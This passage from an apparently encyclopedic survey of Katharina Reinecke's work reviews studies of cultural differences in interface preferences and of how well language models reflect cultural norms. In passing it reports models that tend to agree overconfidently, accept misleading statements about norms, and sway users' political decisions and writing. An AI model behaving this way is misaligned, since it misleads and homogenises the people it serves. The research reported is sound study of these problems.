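Students over 50 opened about 10% more of the material than those under 20. Americans opened 83% of it and Indians 71%. Students from countries with larger primary school classes generally opened fewer pages, and in three of the four courses they also went back less often. Greek students, for example, went back 1.21 times per page visited, and Kenyans 0.83 times. These relationships remained when Guo and Reinecke controlled for age, gender and grades.

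Among certificate earners over 40, how often people went back no longer differed significantly by country. Guo and Reinecke suggest that older people who sign up for such courses are independent learners wherever they went to school. But only about a tenth of all students were over 40, so any difference between countries would have been hard to detect.

Guo and Reinecke point out that class size is also a rough measure of national wealth, so the explanation may have nothing to do with teaching. They mention that some students may just have wanted a certificate for the least effort. Slow or expensive internet access could also make people skip videos. Guo and Reinecke had no direct information about motives and called for interviews and more controlled studies.

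### Volunteers and country averages

LabintheWild and the usage records have different weaknesses. LabintheWild participants all rate pages from the same set under the same instructions, but nothing is at stake for them. People on Doodle and edX are scheduling real meetings or taking real courses, but the meetings and the reasons for taking a course may differ between countries. Reinecke and Bernstein had tested an adapted interface with MOCCA, but Reinecke and her colleagues did not do so in any of these studies, which therefore cannot show that adaptation would help.

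Amanda Baughan, Nigini Oliveira and other members of the Wildlab addressed that question more directly in a 2021 paper with Naomi Yamashita, *Do Cross-Cultural Differences in Visual Attention Patterns Affect Search Efficiency on Websites?* Baughan had led a 2020 study of how a page's complexity and people's preferences affect their searches. Search efficiency is a more practical measure than appeal, since people can like a page and still have trouble finding anything on it.

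All of this evidence comes from people who chose to take part or to use a service. LabintheWild's samples are particularly uneven because it depends on links. By April 2014 it had received 25,072 visits from Macedonia but only 16,108 from India, which has several hundred times as many people. Two Macedonian websites, Crnobelo and Faculteti, had sent 21,401 visitors, so Macedonia's record preference for color may largely reflect the taste of those sites' readers. August, Reinecke and three colleagues reported in 2018 that the choice of advertising slogan can bring in more volunteers but also bias the sample.

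Reinecke and Gajos expected their volunteers to be more educated, richer and more accustomed to the internet than most people, and do not claim that they represent the world. About 73% of the volunteers were in college or had a degree. The two researchers argue that LabintheWild still reaches more kinds of people than a laboratory does, and that it should add to laboratory studies without replacing them. They planned to translate the experiments, which were only in English, and make them work on phones.

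In the Doodle paper, Reinecke and colleagues argued more boldly that comparing Doodle users across countries should make the influence of national culture easier to see. They reasoned that users everywhere are probably younger and more educated than average, so age and education should stay roughly constant. But this works only if the service attracts the same kind of person in each country, and the team itself suggested that Bermuda's high use of Doodle might come from foreigners working there.

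A country's average in the 2014 website study could also rest on very few people. Reinecke and Gajos included any country with at least 1,000 pairs of ratings, which about 42 volunteers could supply. They adjusted the average ratings of individual pages for age, gender and education, but describe no such adjustment for the preferred levels of color and complexity. Preferred colorfulness differed more between people without a high school education and people with doctorates than between Americans and Macedonians, so some of the difference between two countries could come from who happened to volunteer in each.

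For the country comparison, Reinecke and Gajos also left out people who had lived in several countries or had parents of another nationality. This makes the national averages easier to interpret, but these people made up 40% of the volunteers, and Reinecke had said that localization served them badly. She and Gajos published their data and hoped others would use it to answer further questions, including how migration affects preferences.

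## Studies of AI systems and their users, and her public argument

Reinecke's earlier studies were about how software looks and how it guides people through a task. A language model also produces opinions on questions where views vary between cultures, such as whether it is rude to finish everything on one's plate. An AI system's cultural alignment with a group is how closely its answers match that group's values and norms.

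The term covers more than one ability. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 375 papers and, in *CultureMine*, distinguished predicting how people in a culture would answer a values survey from behaving in a way that fits those values. A system could predict the answers well and still give everyone the same advice.

### Whose judgments datasets and models match

Developers train and test many language systems on examples that people have labeled, for instance as hate speech or not. If the people who choose and label the examples have similar backgrounds, the labels may reflect the opinion of one group. Santy, Liang and colleagues, including Reinecke and Sap, tested this in *NLPositionality* (2023) by having volunteers on LabintheWild relabel some of the examples.

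They took 300 examples from Social Chemistry, a dataset on the acceptability of everyday actions, and 300 from DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech. 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 judgments by May 2023. For each group of volunteers, the team averaged the judgments of each example and correlated these averages with the dataset's labels and with the output of AI models. They used GPT-4 and Delphi, a system built to make moral judgments, for acceptability, and GPT-4 and three specialized detectors for hate speech.

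These are some of the correlations for acceptability, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Judgments | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries, such as China and Japan | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
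| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues concluded that the datasets and models mostly match the judgments of Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Nonbinary people and non-native English speakers were among the least aligned groups. DynaHate's hate speech labels correlated at 0.70 with the judgments of native English speakers and at 0.46 with those of non-native speakers.

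Some of the regional gap may be noise. The average for English-speaking countries is based on about 28 judgments per example, and the average for Latin America on about one. One person's judgment is a poor estimate of the average view in a region, which lowers the correlation even if people there generally agree with the model. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because non-native speakers gave about seven judgments per example on acceptability, and their averages still matched Social Chemistry less well than native speakers' did (0.62 compared with 0.76).

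### Judging behavior by a country's norms

That study did not specify whose norms GPT-4 should apply. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors include Sap and Reinecke, tested whether models could apply the norms of a stated country. It appeared at a conference in 2025. The researchers took rules of etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 turn them into 2,633 short stories without place names. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. According to the Atlas, this would be wrong in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation.

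The models had to say whether the behavior was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, with varying amounts of help:

| Information given | Accuracy of the best models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (Mistral-7b-Instruct) | 95.6% |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The country only | 51–56% | Not tested |

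The models also included GPT-3.5-turbo, OLMo and several versions of Llama. The stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on African-Islamic ones. Gifts were the hardest topic, since the rules can depend on their number, color and presentation.

The human score in the middle row comes from only 36 stories about India, China and South Korea, which students from those countries judged. The models' scores cover all 75 countries, so comparing 63% with 92% is not fair.

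Another problem is the neutral stories, on which the leading models averaged only 42% even when they had the rule. Rao and colleagues suspected that the models were overconfident and tended to agree. The label may also be partly to blame. In an example for Mexico, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The correct answer is "neutral" because the story neither follows nor breaks the Mexican norm in question, but a model could reasonably call the behavior acceptable. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) later audited the label.

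The models in both papers are now several generations old. *Cultural Compass* (2026) reports that a regional gap remains in somewhat newer ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash all violated norms from NormAd, but less often for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. On *CultureForest* (2026), a different test of reasoning about norms, GPT-5.2 scored 92% on easy questions but only 53% on medium and 51% on hard ones.

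The best recent evidence comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026). In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, they used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors were in 10 situations each. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did.

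The models' estimates also did a poor job of reflecting which societies were stricter about a given behavior. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. The correlation was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped only a little. Although about 70% of the survey's participants were students, asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved the match.

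These results may not hold for the best current models. Eriksson and colleagues used several later models, including GPT-6, to help review their drafts, but did not test those models.

### Learning values from a cooking game

In NormAd, a model is either given a norm or must have learned it already. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed to have an AI system learn values as children do, by observing people. The team, which included Reinecke, Meltzoff and Rao, published the study in *PLOS One* in 2025.

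They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of them White and 110 Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each participant controlled a chef who earned points by making onion soup. A computer controlled a second chef, whose onions were farther from the stove and who asked for help. Participants could help by leaving onions on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup. The team expected Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist.

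In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was not significant in a later round, after participants had taken a turn in the worse kitchen. Ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so ethnicity was a weak predictor of what an individual would do.

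Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, such as points, and finds the actions that earn the most of it. The inverse method starts with people's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. The team used 2,958 sequences from the first round, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion was in the participant's own pot or on the shared counter. They trained one system on data from the Latino participants, one on data from the White participants, and two more on examples of only sharing or only cooking.

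They then measured how much each system had learned to value sharing:

sharing ratio = average reward on the way to sharing an onion ÷ average reward on the way to cooking it

The system trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and cooking-only systems. For the transfer test, the team put the Latino and White systems in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same in one. The Latino system had the higher ratio in all six.

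So the method can detect a difference between two groups, and the difference carries over to rearranged kitchens. This is a limited test of generalization, because the new kitchens had the same onions, pots and shared counter, and the researchers had chosen what information the systems could use, including whether an onion was on that counter. The method also can't separate culture from other differences between the two samples.

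Oliveira and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it covered two groups, modeled only their average behavior, relied on hand-picked features and tested one narrow kind of altruism. Meltzoff told Joseph that doing this on a broader scale would be challenging because values differ so much between communities.

### Effects on users

A mismatch in values matters more if users go along with the AI. A 2025 Wildlab paper by Jillian Fisher, Reinecke and seven colleagues states its main finding in its title, "Biased AI can influence political decision-making". Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had found that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more uniform and more Western. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), tested whether people would rely on such suggestions less if they first saw a description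 of the AI's values.

The 149 participants, about half of them from India and half from the United States, each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favorite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. To describe "the AI's values", the team put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to GPT-4o and showed its answers as bar charts. There were four groups:

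| Group | Participants | Before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | Answered the values questions themselves |
| Overview only | 39 | Saw the AI's answers |
| Questions, then overview | 34 | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers |
| Questions, then comparison | 36 | Answered the questions, then saw both sets of answers side by side |

The AI supplied 36% of the final text in the baseline group and 24% in the overview-only group. Gao and colleagues report an average reduction of 20% across the three groups that saw the AI's values, but only the overview-only group differed significantly from the baseline. They had expected the side-by-side comparison to help most, but it did not. Overall, the AI supplied 44% of the text for Indian participants and 18% for Americans.

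Even the one significant result is doubtful. The overview-only group was also the only one whose members had not yet answered 15 questions about their own values, so the questions might account for the difference. A fairer comparison is between the baseline and the group that answered the questions and then saw the overview, and that group's reliance was not significantly lower. The analysis also seems to treat each participant's two texts as if different people had written them. People who rely on the AI once will probably do so again, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

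Results on originality were also mixed. Texts in the overview-only group were less alike than those in the baseline group, with an average similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.53, but texts in the other two groups were more alike, at 0.58 and 0.60. Gao and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the charts, so participants may have been responding to being told that an AI has values at all. The idea is easy enough to test that it deserves another study, with all groups answering the questions at the same point.

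### The argument of *Digital Culture Shock*

In her book, Reinecke uses "digital culture shock" to mean the experience and influence of using technology that does not fit one's cultural practices or norms. She told UW News that technology is "never culturally neutral". For example, early language models produced sentences such as "I am proud to be an American", and image generators drew churches when people asked for houses of worship. She expects that self-driving cars trained in the United States would have trouble on roads shared with tuk-tuks and donkey carts.

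Reinecke thinks the most consequential mistake is to assume that one size fits all. Many apps are meant to make people more efficient, but she said that people in many East Asian cultures need time to build a relationship before they trust information from a person or an AI. This is a generalization about a very large region, and critics objected to similar generalizations in her early work. She also made the commercial argument that products can fail in cultures they were not designed for.

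Her argument about cultural imperialism mainly concerns where technology is designed. Most technology comes from the United States or follows American conventions, and it reflects values that many of its users do not share. As a result, she said, technologies are slowly becoming more alike. This can happen without anyone intending it. She said it would be less of a problem if there were technology centers around the world designing for different values.

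Reinecke's claim that technology is never neutral is the easiest part of her argument to defend, since every interface needs some color scheme and every chatbot some standard of politeness. It is harder to establish how much this matters. She said "we found" that the way language models speak and the values they convey match only a tiny portion of the world's population. If she meant NLPositionality, this is too strong, because GPT-4's judgments matched those of volunteers from Confucian countries as closely as those of volunteers from English-speaking ones, although the volunteers may not be typical of their countries.

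Eriksson and colleagues provide better support for the idea of an American default. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the models' own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. But the answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the default apparently reflects how the models represent America.

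Publishers Weekly reviewed *Digital Culture Shock* (2025) favorably, calling it "a fascinating study on culture and tech". The short review does not examine the evidence, but one of its examples shows how hard the book's argument can be to prove. Uber struggled in Bangladesh because people there are used to negotiating fares and because only 11% of them had internet access in 2016. The lack of access would have been a problem for Uber however well its app suited the culture.

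### Should AI adapt to its users' cultures?

If a single design does not suit everyone, AI could adapt to each user, as MOCCA did with to-do lists. Meltzoff gave Joseph the example of teachers in Seattle and East Asia who ask an AI how to improve their interactions with students. The teachers would probably get similar advice, though students in the two places expect different things from a teacher.

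To give better advice, the AI needs accurate information about local norms. The models in the study by Eriksson and colleagues had correlations of about 0.3, which means they captured roughly a tenth of the variation between societies. Adapting to a user's country would therefore often mean adapting to a mistaken idea of it.

An assistant also has to account for whether the norms apply to the particular user. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas covers only the dominant culture of each country, and that treating culture as fixed may perpetuate stereotypes. For example, an assistant that generalized from the cooking game and treated Latino users as generous and White users as self-interested would be wrong about many people.

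Imitating how users speak carries a different risk. Rao and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a language model with a persona designed for a particular group, such as Black Americans, can increase trust and comfort. But they warn that too much adaptation may seem manipulative, as if the AI were taking a shortcut to the group's acceptance.

Jeffrey Basoah, Reinecke and seven colleagues studied Black users of AI writing tools in a 2025 paper, "Should AI Mimic People?" Gao and colleagues cite it for the finding that users can feel such tools represent their culture and way of speaking inadequately and were not designed with them in mind. This is a good reason to make the tools better at understanding how people write, but it doesn't show that people want an AI to talk like them. Reinecke's center, Globe.AI, has not settled how far AI should adapt and lists the effects of such mimicry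 among its research questions.

One way to reduce both risks is to let users decide. Rao and colleagues recommend that AI adapt to users' stated preferences and let them opt out. Another is to adapt only when the request calls for it, as Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *CoCoA*. They trained models to rank a Korean drink above espresso when a sentence is about Korean drinks, but to rank the two equally when it is about someone drinking alone at home. When the sentence contained a cultural cue, the trained models ranked items from the wrong culture higher in 24% of comparisons, down from 43% before training. This approach avoids guessing who the user is, but it covers only things like food and names, which are much simpler than values.

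There are also norms that an AI should not adapt at all. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms. Some were universal, such as the ban on torture, and others were local, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. GPT-4.1 classified 70% of the universal norms as specific to a culture. Six other models classified more than 97% of all the norms correctly, but 40–42% of their responses were harmful when the team showed them statements that misrepresented whom a norm applies to. "Harmful" is a broad category that includes accepting a false claim about table manners, and GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and judged the responses. Still, the models that best identified which norms are universal did not reliably apply that distinction in their responses.
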